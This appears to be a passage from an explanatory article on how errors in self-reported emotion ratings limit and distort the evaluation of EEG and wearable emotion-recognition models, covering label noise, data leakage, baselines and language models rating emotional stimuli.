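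The last problem comes from differences between people. In DEAP, participants rated an average of 59% of the videos as highly arousing, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across participants. Some participants probably found the music more exciting. Others may have used 6 instead of 5 to mean "neither calm nor excited", in which case their labels are "high" for videos that left them indifferent.

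### An error of 1.2 points

Suppose that a participant's true feeling has a value $t$ on a continuous scale from 1 to 9, and that her mark equals $t$ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that her mark falls on the wrong side of 5 is

$$P(\text{wrong side}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|t-5|}{1.2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

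| True value | Chance of the wrong label |
|---|---|
| 5.1 | 47% |
| 5.5 | 34% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.6% |

The same error is almost harmless for a strong feeling and ruinous for a mild one. How many labels are wrong overall therefore depends on how many feelings are mild. Suppose that true values average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The marks then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.6^2+1.2^2}=2$, and their correlation with the true values is $1.6/2=0.8$. The share of wrong labels is

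$$\frac{\arccos(0.8)}{\pi} \approx 0.20$$

or one label in five, even though the ratings themselves are reasonably good.

Researchers often divide each recording into short segments and give every segment the whole clip's label. With one-second segments, DEAP's 1,280 arousal ratings become 76,800 labels. This gives a neural network more examples but no more information about what people felt. If a participant's mark is on the wrong side of 5, all 60 copies are wrong, and the errors can't cancel out as independent errors would.

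### Dropping the middle, or keeping the number

Some researchers discard ratings near the cut. In the example above, removing all marks between 4 and 6 would discard about 38% of the recordings and reduce the share of wrong labels among the rest from 20% to 10%. This can be sensible for training, but in the test data it makes the task easier, because the remaining feelings are stronger and their labels more accurate. The score of a model that always detected the true side of 5 would rise from 80% to 90% without any improvement in the model. The test data should include the middle ratings because a wristband also has to work when its wearer feels only slightly tense.

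Regression avoids the cut altogether by training the model to predict the number. If the error in the marks is unrelated to the signals and averages zero, the expected squared difference between a prediction $f$ and a mark $y$ is

$$E\left[(y-f)^2\right] = E\left[(t-f)^2\right] + 1.2^2$$

The error adds the same 1.44 whatever the model predicts, so with enough data the best model is still the one that comes closest to the true feeling. With few recordings, the error makes that model harder to find. Regression also treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which may not be how people use the scale. When the signals are weak, its predictions tend to be close to the average.

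Hoffsommer and colleagues used regression to predict DEAP's SAM ratings and report a typical error (root mean square) of about 0.6 points with all the EEG channels. Their training and test data included the same people, so this is a poor guide to the error for a new person. They also describe an error of 2.01 from eye movements as noticeably better than the 3.40 from random guesses. A fairer comparison is with always predicting the average rating, which gives an error equal to the standard deviation of the ratings. If that is about 2, the eye-movement model did almost no better than predicting the average.

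Soft labels are a compromise between two classes and a number. Instead of "high", the target is a probability that the true feeling was high. With the values from the example, a mark of $y$ gives

$$p_{\text{high}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y-5}{1.5}\right)$$

The divisor is 1.5 rather than 1.2 because error is more likely to have moved an extreme mark away from the middle, so the true value is probably somewhat closer to 5.

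| Mark | Ordinary label | Soft label (probability of "high") |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Low | 50% |
| 5.5 | High | 63% |
| 7.0 | High | 91% |
| 8.0 | High | 98% |

A network that outputs 60% for a mark of 5.5 is now penalised very little, whereas an ordinary label would push it towards 100%. Even a crude version may help. Kukhilava and colleagues made every label 1% less certain, regardless of the rating, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point for some models. Giordano and colleagues used another kind of soft label, training speech models on all five listeners' votes, and these models also gave more realistic probabilities.

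It is hard to choose how soft the labels should be because the formula depends on the size of the rating error. DEAP provides no direct estimate of that error, since each participant rated each video only once. Assuming too much error trains the model to make uncertain predictions about feelings that people reported accurately.

### Comparing people with themselves

Subtracting each person's average removes differences in how generously people mark. If $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of clip $j$ and $\bar{y}_i$ is that person's average, the centred label is

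$$y'_{ij} = y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i$$

Suppose Anna's ratings average 6.8 and Ben's average 4.2, and both rate a clip 6. Anna's centred label is −0.8 and Ben's is 1.8. If Anna's average is high only because she tends to use the upper part of the scale, centring improves the labels. But if she enjoyed nearly every clip, centring gives a negative label to a clip she found pleasant.

Since most people in the study by Cloos and colleagues placed neutral near the middle, a person's low or high average will often reflect real feelings. It seems better to ask participants which mark they would give if they felt neutral, and to subtract that mark instead of their average. Centring also has limited benefit. In the invented example used earlier to explain reliability, differences between people's averages account for only 0.5 of a total variance of 4.5, or 11%.

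Centring also requires ratings from each new user. If a person's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, their average over five practice clips has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and subtracting it could make the labels worse. With 40 clips the standard error falls to about 0.3, but few people would rate that many before using an app.

The computer scientists Georgios Yannakakis and Carlos Busso and the psychologist Roddy Cowie argue that emotions are ordinal by nature, because people judge a feeling by comparing it with other feelings. Someone may be unsure whether a song deserves a 6 or a 7 but quite sure that it was more exciting than the previous one. If so, a model should learn which of two recordings had the higher arousal instead of a number for each.

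DEAP's 40 ratings per participant give $40\times39/2=780$ pairs. The order within each pair stays the same if a participant's marks are all a point too high, and it doesn't depend on the steps of the scale being equal. Random error can still reverse it. The difference between two marks contains the error of both, so with an error of 1.2 in each mark, its standard deviation is about 1.7. Two feelings that are truly one point apart then come out in the wrong order 28% of the time. Under the same assumptions as before, one pair in five is in the wrong order, the same as the share of wrong labels with a cut at 5.

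Researchers can reduce this share by keeping only pairs with clearly different marks. A minimum gap of two points would keep slightly under half of the pairs and leave about 7% in the wrong order. As with dropping the middle ratings, this is reasonable for training but makes a test easier. The 780 pairs also come from only 40 marks, so one careless mark affects 39 of them.

Asking people to compare clips directly might give better pairs than deriving them from ratings, because participants do not have to convert a feeling into a number. They do have to remember the earlier clip, however. A more basic limitation is that a ranking has no neutral point. If a participant disliked all 40 videos, the model can learn which one was least unpleasant but not that she disliked it. Ranking therefore suits an app that has to tell whether a patient feels worse than last week, but not a system that has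 to decide whether someone feels bad at all.

### Asking again

Averaging several ratings attacks random error directly. If the errors are independent, the average of $k$ ratings has an error of $1.2/\sqrt{k}$ points.

| Ratings averaged | Typical error | Chance that a true 5.5 gets the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 20% |

The improvement near the cut is slow, and the figures in this table are optimistic because participants may remember their first mark or react less strongly to a clip they have already seen. Repeating a few clips to measure the error is usually more useful than repeating them all to reduce it. A researcher can use the measured error to decide how soft to make the labels.

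### Letting the brain signal revise the rating

Other methods use the recordings to look for wrong labels. In *Physiological Prior-Driven Label Enhancement for Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use EEG to identify training labels that may be wrong. Their method, PhyDA, treats each training participant separately and works on one-second segments.

1. It estimates how noisy the person's EEG is. The power of brain activity normally falls as frequency rises, and the method compares how steeply it falls at each electrode.
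2. It uses this noise score as the share of the person's segments to flag as unusual.
3. It trains a simple classifier on the other segments and their original labels, then uses it to estimate the probability of each class for every segment.
4. It doubts a label if the segment looks unusual and the classifier gives the original label a low probability, weighing the two signs together.
5. It replaces each doubtful label with a mixture of the original and the classifier's probabilities.

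With two classes, let $c$ be the classifier's probability for the original label. The weight of that label after the revision is

$$w = c + (1-c)\,c = 2c-c^2$$

If the participant's rating was "high" and the classifier gives "high" a probability of 0.3, the revised label is 51% high, which is close to undecided. At a probability of 0.1, the revised label is 19% high, so the method has in effect reversed the participant's rating. For a doubtful label, this happens whenever $c$ is below about 0.29.

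Zhu and colleagues tested PhyDA with seven neural networks, each time leaving one participant out of training. On DEAP, average accuracy in classifying arousal as high or low rose from 62.2% to 65.0%. Always answering "high" would score about 59%. The researchers did not revise the test participant's labels, so the gain did not come from changing the test answers. Two rival methods also improved accuracy, by 2.4 and 1.6 percentage points, and PhyDA's advantage over them across all the datasets was not statistically significant.

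Better accuracy does not show that the revised labels are closer to what people felt. The noise score describes the recording, not the rating, so a loose electrode can lead the method to treat more of a participant's labels as unreliable, however carefully she marked them. Zhu and colleagues also note that the slope of the EEG spectrum is sensitive to arousal, so what the method counts as noise may partly reflect the arousal that the model has to predict.

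The physiological score was not essential to the gain either. For one network on DEAP, the full method raised accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. When the team replaced the score with a fixed 10% for everyone, accuracy still reached 65.8%, more than half of the full improvement. They did not test softening the same number of labels at random, which would show how much of the gain comes simply from making the network less certain.

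The results on SEED and SEED-IV are a stronger reason for doubt. PhyDA raised average accuracy by 2.7 points on SEED and 3.3 points on SEED-IV, about as much as on DEAP. Zhu and colleagues describe the labels of both datasets as self-reports, but Kukhilava and colleagues say the researchers assigned them to the clips. If so, these labels contained no rating errors to remove, and the test labels followed the same rule as the training labels. The similar gains suggest that the method helps mainly in other ways, perhaps by reducing the influence of poor recordings.

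Zhu and colleagues also plotted the segments and found that the softened labels lay mostly along the boundary between the classes, which they take as support for the method. But the method chooses which labels to soften partly by its classifier's low confidence in them, so the plot would look much the same even if the participants' ratings had been right.

Revising labels risks making them agree with the input. Suppose a woman truthfully rates her arousal at 8, but her EEG resembles her calmer recordings. The method may move her label towards "low". The model will then train on fewer examples of strong feelings that don't show in the EEG, which are the cases where it is likely to fail. Deleting the trials on which rating and signal disagree causes the same problem to a greater degree.

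An independent test could use a second rating that the method never receives. Participants would watch some clips twice, with other clips in between, and the method would revise the first label using only the first mark and the first recording. The researcher would then look at the recordings whose label had moved to the other side of 5. If a share $q$ of the original labels was wrong, and the second mark falls on the correct side with probability $a$, the share of second marks that support the revision is

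$$qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

With $a=0.8$, the share of second marks that support the revisions is 62% if 70% of the revisions were correct, and 38% if only 30% were. When $a$ is above one half, a majority of second marks supports the revisions only if most of the revisions were correct. Because reactions may fade on a second viewing, the researcher should also check clips with similar first marks that the method left alone. If their second marks moved just as far, the EEG added nothing. The test can miss participants who misunderstand the arousal row, since they will probably do so both times.

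DEAP has no repeated clips, but it allows a rougher check for valence. Participants' valence ratings correlated at 0.62 on average with their liking ratings. A researcher could revise the valence labels from EEG alone and see whether the revised labels agree better with the liking ratings than the original labels do. The comparison favours the original labels, because participants rated valence and liking within moments of each other, so a passing mood could have affected both. Closer agreement would therefore be good evidence that the revision had removed error, but weaker agreement would be hard to interpret.

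## Judging a model that is scored against these labels

Suppose a wristband predicts its wearer's SAM arousal ratings with a correlation of 0.40. To judge that figure, a reader needs to know the highest correlation possible given the error in the ratings, and the highest a model could reach without detecting any feeling.

### The best possible score

Write each rating as $y=t+u$, where $t$ is the person's true state and $u$ is random error unrelated to it. A model that always output $t$ would correlate with the ratings at

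$$\frac{\text{Cov}(t,\,t+u)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(t)\,\text{Var}(y)}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(t)}{\text{Var}(y)}}=\sqrt{R}$$

where $R$ is the reliability of a single rating. If $R$ is 0.50, even a perfect model reaches only 0.71, so the wristband's 0.40 is a little over half of what was possible. A perfect model would still predict the rating better than the wearer's own second rating of the same clip. The two ratings would correlate at only 0.50, because both contain error.

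The limit is lower if the model's predictions vary between training runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies models that predict how authentic images look to people, measures each network's reliability, $R_{\text{model}}$, as the average correlation between the predictions of ten separately trained versions. The limit is then $\sqrt{R\,R_{\text{model}}}$, where $R$ is the reliability of the ratings. If $R$ is 0.50 and $R_{\text{model}}$ is 0.80, the limit is 0.63.

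For two classes, let $a$ be the share of recordings on which the model gives the true class, and $e$ the share of labels that are wrong. The score is

$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e$$

The second term counts recordings on which model and label are both wrong and therefore agree. With $a=0.90$ and $e=0.20$, the score is 0.74, and a perfect model would get 0.80. Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$a=\frac{s-e}{1-2e}$$

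so a score of 62% would correspond to a true accuracy of 70%. A score of 95% would correspond to 125%, which is impossible. In that case the labels are better than assumed, or the model has learned something other than the true state.

Label error and a weak model often occur together. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tests a model that estimates how safe streets look in photographs. The model's estimates correlated at 0.262 with the average of about seven people's ratings per image. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, which limited the correlation any model could be expected to reach with these averages to 0.737. With error-free labels, the correlation would have been about 0.36, so label error lowered the model's score, but the model was weak even after correcting for it.

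The limit is itself an estimate. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analysed four common ways to estimate the limit for models of brain activity and found that existing methods underestimate it in various settings. A model that seems to have reached the limit may therefore still have room to improve.

### Label errors that a model can learn

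Both formulas assume that label errors are independent of the model's input and its mistakes, which is often false. With a cut at 5, mild feelings get the most wrong labels and are also the hardest for a model to classify. Suppose half of the recordings show mild feelings, with 35% wrong labels and a true accuracy of 80%, and the other half show strong feelings, with 5% wrong labels and a true accuracy of 100%. The averages are again $e=0.20$ and $a=0.90$, but the score is 77% instead of 74%.

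Systematic error is a bigger problem. Suppose the ratings in a dataset have a variance of 4, of which 2 comes from feeling, 0.8 from what people know about the clips (for example, that funerals are sad) and 1.2 from random error. When participants rate the clips again, their knowledge affects the second rating in the same way, so the reliability is 0.70 and the apparent limit is 0.84.

| What the model outputs | Correlation with the ratings | Correlation with the feeling |
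|---|---|---|
| The feeling alone | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| The feeling plus the knowledge | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The second model would score higher against the ratings, even though it detects feeling less accurately. A model that receives the video, or signals that reveal which video is playing, could easily have this problem.

### An audit of 101 studies

Many published scores on DEAP are far higher than these limits would lead one to expect. To find out why, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, examined 101 journal articles from 2017 to 2023 that used DEAP's EEG recordings. They chose the articles mainly by number of citations and checked each for four errors that cause data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training or tuning and inflates its score.

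| Error | Studies with the error | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of one recording in both the training and the test data | 58 | 4 |
| Settings tuned on the test data | 33 | 13 |
| Features or models picked by their test score | 31 | – |
| Features reduced using the whole dataset | 27 | 8 |

88 studies (87%) had at least one of the errors, and 46 had two or more. The problem in the last row is worse than it looks, because only 37 studies reduced their features, and only two of those clearly did so correctly.

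Only eight of the articles supplied a working link to code or models, so Khan and colleagues mostly had to judge from the text, and some of their verdicts may be wrong. Two members of the group independently assessed every article, and the whole group settled disagreements. The 13 studies without a detected error may include some that described too little for an error to be found.

Leakage may also spread because new results are compared with earlier ones. A researcher who avoids leakage and gets 60% will find it hard to publish in a field where 95% looks normal. Of 21 comparable studies that listed previous results, only four included one better than their own. Thirteen left out at least three better results that had already been published.

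### Brain waves from a watermelon

Khan and colleagues made the errors deliberately to measure their effect. They first classified valence as high or low for each DEAP participant using whole one-minute recordings, with about 53% accuracy. They then cut the recordings into segments and split these at random between training and test data. Accuracy rose to over 90% with six segments per recording and to nearly 100% with sixty. When they kept all segments of a recording in the same set, accuracy stayed at about 52% regardless of the number of segments.

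The classifier gives each test segment the most common label among the five most similar training segments. EEG changes slowly for reasons unrelated to emotion, so segments from the same one-minute recording tend to look alike. Each recording has sixty segments, and a fifth of all segments are held out for testing, so each test segment has about 47 others from its own recording in the training data, all with the same correct label. The classifier can therefore label a test segment correctly just by matching it to others from the same recording.

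Khan and colleagues then put a 64-electrode cap on a watermelon and recorded for more than an hour. They took 40 one-minute stretches and labelled each "high" or "low" at random. Accuracy rose with finer segments in the same way, although there was no emotion to detect.

The other errors also inflated scores. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two classes. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

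| Data | Features chosen on all data | Features chosen on training data | Settings tuned on test data | Settings tuned on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP, valence | 75% | 59% | 83% | 59% |
| DEAP, arousal | 70% | 54% | 79% | 54% |
| Watermelon | 64% | 47% | 78% | 51% |

Tuning on the test data is so harmful here because each test set held only 12 recordings (30% of 40). If 20 independent classifiers each label 12 recordings by coin toss, the best of them will be right about 76% of the time on average. Trying many settings and reporting the best one inflates accuracy in much the same way.

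A very high score on DEAP is therefore not evidence that people's ratings are accurate. If a participant marked 7 by mistake, a classifier that recognises which one-minute recording a test segment came from will give the segment the same mistaken label, and the scoring will count it as correct. A classifier can score just as well on recordings from a watermelon with random labels.

### Why a low score is hard to interpret

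It would be equally wrong to conclude from an honest 54% that the ratings are worthless. A weak signal is enough to explain it. If a signal and the ratings follow bell curves, correlate at $r$, and the cut falls at the average, the best accuracy that the signal allows is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives an accuracy of 57.7% for the estimated correlation of 0.24 between one person's arousal ratings and skin conductance. Removing the random error from the ratings would raise the correlation to about 0.27 and the accuracy to 58.7%. Label error would therefore account for one percentage point of the shortfall, and nearly all the rest would come from the weak relationship between skin conductance and felt arousal. These proportions may differ in other data.

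With few recordings, a model cannot learn a faint pattern well, and its measured accuracy is uncertain. If accuracy has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between people, the average over DEAP's 32 participants has a standard error of 1.8 points. A measured accuracy of 54% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 50.5% to 57.5%.

Some tests can separate these causes.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to it |
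|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Shuffle the labels between whole recordings and repeat the entire analysis | Accuracy stays above chance |
| Label error | Average two ratings of each test recording | The correlation rises by the predicted amount |
| Small sample | Train on 10, 20 and 30 people | Accuracy is still rising at 30 |
| Faulty sensor or processing | Use the same recordings to tell rest from watching a clip | The model fails at this too |
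| Weak link between signal and feeling | All of the above | None of them explains the low score |

In the first test, all segments of a recording must receive the same shuffled label. If each segment gets its own random label, a model can't succeed by copying labels from neighbouring segments, so the test doesn't detect the leak.

In the second test, averaging two ratings should multiply the correlation by $\sqrt{2/(1+R)}$, however good or bad the model is, provided that the feeling has not faded by the second viewing. With $R=0.50$, the wristband's correlation would rise from 0.40 to 0.46, then to 0.51 with four ratings, and level off at 0.57 as more were added. If the correlation does not rise, random label error was not limiting it. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) derives a similar curve for medical predictions based on repeated measurements. It adds that the best possible accuracy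 depends on the relevance of what is measured to the outcome, as well as on reliability.

### Three baselines

A model should score higher than any baseline that uses no information about how the person is reacting. The simplest baseline, the majority class, always gives the more common answer. A second gives the person's own average rating. It's available only when the model has earlier ratings from that person, but it matters then because a model can identify people by their heartbeat or EEG and learn who tends to give high ratings. A third gives the clip's average rating from everyone except the person being tested, and researchers seem to overlook this one most often.

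These baselines can be strong, as shown by the invented variances used earlier to explain reliability: 0.5 for people, 1.2 for clips, 1.6 for individual reactions to particular clips and 1.2 for random error. The accuracies are for ratings split at the average.

| Information behind the prediction | Correlation with the ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| The person's average | 0.33 | 61% |
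| The clip's average | 0.52 | 67% |
| Both averages | 0.61 | 71% |
| The person's true reaction to each clip | 0.86 | 83% |

A model could be right two thirds of the time for people it wasn't trained on just by recognising which clip was playing, as Hoffsommer and colleagues' eye-movement model probably did. Pupil size and brain activity can also reveal which clip is playing.

Testing on new people does not stop a model from relying on which video was shown. If 31 people in the training data watched the same 40 videos as the person left out, the model can learn how each video affects the signals and output that video's average rating. Researchers have to leave out videos as well as people, so that the test contains only new people watching new videos. Alternatively, they can subtract each video's average from its ratings and test whether the model predicts what remains, which is the part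 a device for individuals has to get right.

### Results on new people

In the broadest recent comparison, by Kukhilava and colleagues, the four networks did not beat the majority class on DEAP. Their results for new people on four of the other datasets were similar, with two exceptions.

| Dataset and label | Best network | Majority class |
|---|---|---|
| AMIGOS, arousal | 60% | 66% |
| AMIGOS, valence | 55% | 56% |
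| DREAMER, arousal | 48% | 52% |
| DREAMER, valence | 60% | 59% |
| MAHNOB-HCI, arousal | 54% | 34% |
| MAHNOB-HCI, valence | 57% | 55% |
| SEED-IV, four emotions | 45% | 31% |

The gain for arousal on MAHNOB-HCI is probably an artefact of the baseline, which is right only 34% of the time. With two classes, reversing its answers would give 66%. A baseline can score this low when the classes are almost equal in size. Leaving out someone who mostly gives high ratings makes "low" the majority among the rest, so the baseline predicts "low" for that person and is mostly wrong. The gain on SEED-IV looks real, but, as with SEED, a model could achieve it just by recognising the clip.

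Zhu and colleagues report better results for arousal on DEAP. Before they revised any labels, their seven networks scored between 55% and 66% on new people. The most accurate one had a weighted F1 score of only 0.58, which suggests that its predictions were heavily skewed towards the more common class. TSception, the one network in both studies, scored 54% in the first and 63% in the second. Both studies tested it on new people from the same dataset, but the two teams used different cuts, segment lengths and EEG processing. A difference of nine points from such choices makes an improvement of two or three points unimpressive.

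Results from wearable sensors vary more. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) classifies arousal in EmoWear, a wearable-sensor dataset, and tests on people left out of training. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, reached 54% to 56% accuracy. The reported precision and recall imply that about 55% of the labels were "low", so logistic regression did no better than always answering "low" would. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 69% to 79% from similar summaries of the signals.

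Those accuracies are high for people the model wasn't trained on, perhaps too high. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, as in the earlier example, a score of 79% would imply a true accuracy of 98%, which is hard to believe for a model that uses heartbeat and sweat. EmoWear's labels may be better than that, but the forest may also have learned patterns specific to each clip, which could be checked by testing it on new clips. The paper gives the spread of most of these accuracies as 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. This can hardly be the spread between people, which is around 10 points in the EEG studies, so it is little help in predicting how well the method would work for a new wearer.

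*Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) used wearable heart and skin sensors on people watching film clips, and its best accuracy for arousal was 53.4%. The paper concludes that the model learned meaningful patterns because it beat random guessing. If the choice was between "high" and "low", 53.4% would be barely above a coin toss, and with slightly imbalanced classes, a model could reach it by always guessing the more common one.

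Data from outside the laboratory are still scarce, and the largest recent study measured mental load rather than affect. In *GazeMind* (2026), 152 people wore smart glasses during tasks and reported their mental load every 15 to 30 seconds, which gave over 10,000 labels. Each new user first completes a short calibration session, so the results apply to people the system has already measured. Frequent labels and calibration would also suit arousal. But the difficulty of two of the tasks rose and fell in a fixed order, so a model needs to beat the average load reported at each difficulty level, just as a model tested on films needs to beat each clip's average rating.

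### Predicting the average person

Models that predict normative ratings of words and pictures score much higher, largely because their target is an average, which is far more reliable. *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales* describes models trained on average word ratings, with at least 15 raters per word. These models scored 0.83 for valence and 0.62 for arousal when predicting the average ratings of words outside their training data.

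General-purpose AI models can rate emotional stimuli without special training. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) ran the language model GPT-4o twenty times on rating tasks people had done and averaged its answers. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) tested image-capable models on three picture libraries: the IAPS, the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) and LAI-GAI, a set of AI-generated pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average correlation with human ratings on all three.

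| Model and material | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OASIS photographs | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, English words | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, IAPS | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, NAPS | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, LAI-GAI | 0.97 | 0.39 |

LAI-GAI has separate scales for positive and negative feeling, and the model reached 0.97 on both. Nowicki and colleagues ran the newest of these tests in March 2026, and later models may well do better. Some of the agreement may come from memorization, since tables of word norms are public and could have been in a language model's training data.

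Valence predictions are close to the limit set by disagreement among raters, but arousal predictions are not. Nowicki and colleagues compare each correlation with the agreement between two halves of the human raters. For arousal on LAI-GAI, the model's correlation was 0.39 and the agreement between halves was 0.69, so by that measure the model reached 56% of the human level. This overstates the model's performance, because the average of all the raters is more reliable than the average of half of them. Agreement of 0.69 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.82 for the full average, so a perfect model would correlate with it at 0.90. The model reached 43% of that.

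The vagueness of "arousal" probably causes part of the trouble here too. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight language models rate over 100,000 words five times each. Differences in how particular models rated particular words made up 4.8% of the variation for valence and 22.6% for arousal, so the models, like people, disagree more about arousal than about valence. Context may also matter. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) finds that directions inside a language model match people's word ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, and argues that isolated words lack the situation that arousal depends on.

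A model's ratings can also correlate highly with human ratings and still be consistently too high or too low. On the IAPS, Gemini 3 Flash missed the average arousal rating by 1.65 points on the nine-point scale. Nowicki and colleagues found that the models tended to overestimate how strongly people react, so they recommend using the models for a first selection of pictures but not as a replacement for human norms.

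The prompts show what these models predict. Nowicki and colleagues asked how much of an emotion an image would elicit in an average person. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* asks how "a person" feels when reading a word. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, kept the original instructions for human raters, which ask how arousing "you" think a word is. They too scored the answers against human averages. None of these tasks requires a model to feel anything or to detect what a particular reader feels.

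Such a model predicts individuals' ratings much less well. With the invented variances above, a model that correlates at 0.87 with the norms would correlate at only about $0.87\times0.52\approx0.45$ with single ratings. Adding information about the rater has helped little so far. In a test they call exploratory, Nowicki and colleagues gave two models each rater's age, gender, country and mood. The effects were small and inconsistent, and age, gender and country alone often made the predictions worse. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model may follow the general pleasantness of pictures without capturing how older and younger people differ.

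### What a system may be said to detect

The words "detects emotion" cover several abilities that call for different tests.

| What the model did in the test | Fair description |
|---|---|
| Beat the majority class and the person's average on new recordings of people in the training data | Predicts some of these people's ratings |
| Beat the clip's average rating for new people | Detects part of what makes one person's rating differ from others' |
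| Did the same with new clips | Detects this in strangers watching unfamiliar material |
| Matched normative ratings | Predicts how people will rate something on average |
| Matched onlookers' ratings | Predicts how someone comes across |

"Ratings" is the right word in the first three rows, even for an excellent model. To replace it with "feelings", a developer also needs evidence, which accuracy figures can't provide, that participants reported what they felt instead of what they knew about the clip.

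A reader of a paper on such a system can get a long way with eight questions:

1. Who gave the ratings, and what exactly did the instructions ask?
2. Did the researchers separate training and test data before cutting recordings into segments?
3. Did they choose features, settings and the final model without looking at test scores?
4. Were the people in the test new to the model, and were the clips?
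5. Does the result beat the majority class, the person's average where the model could learn it, and the clip's average?
6. Does the paper report balanced accuracy or F1, and does the stated spread refer to people or to repeated runs?
7. How reliable is a single rating in this dataset, and is the score plausible given that limit?
8. If the score is low, did the researchers test whether the labels, the signals or the sample size were to blame?
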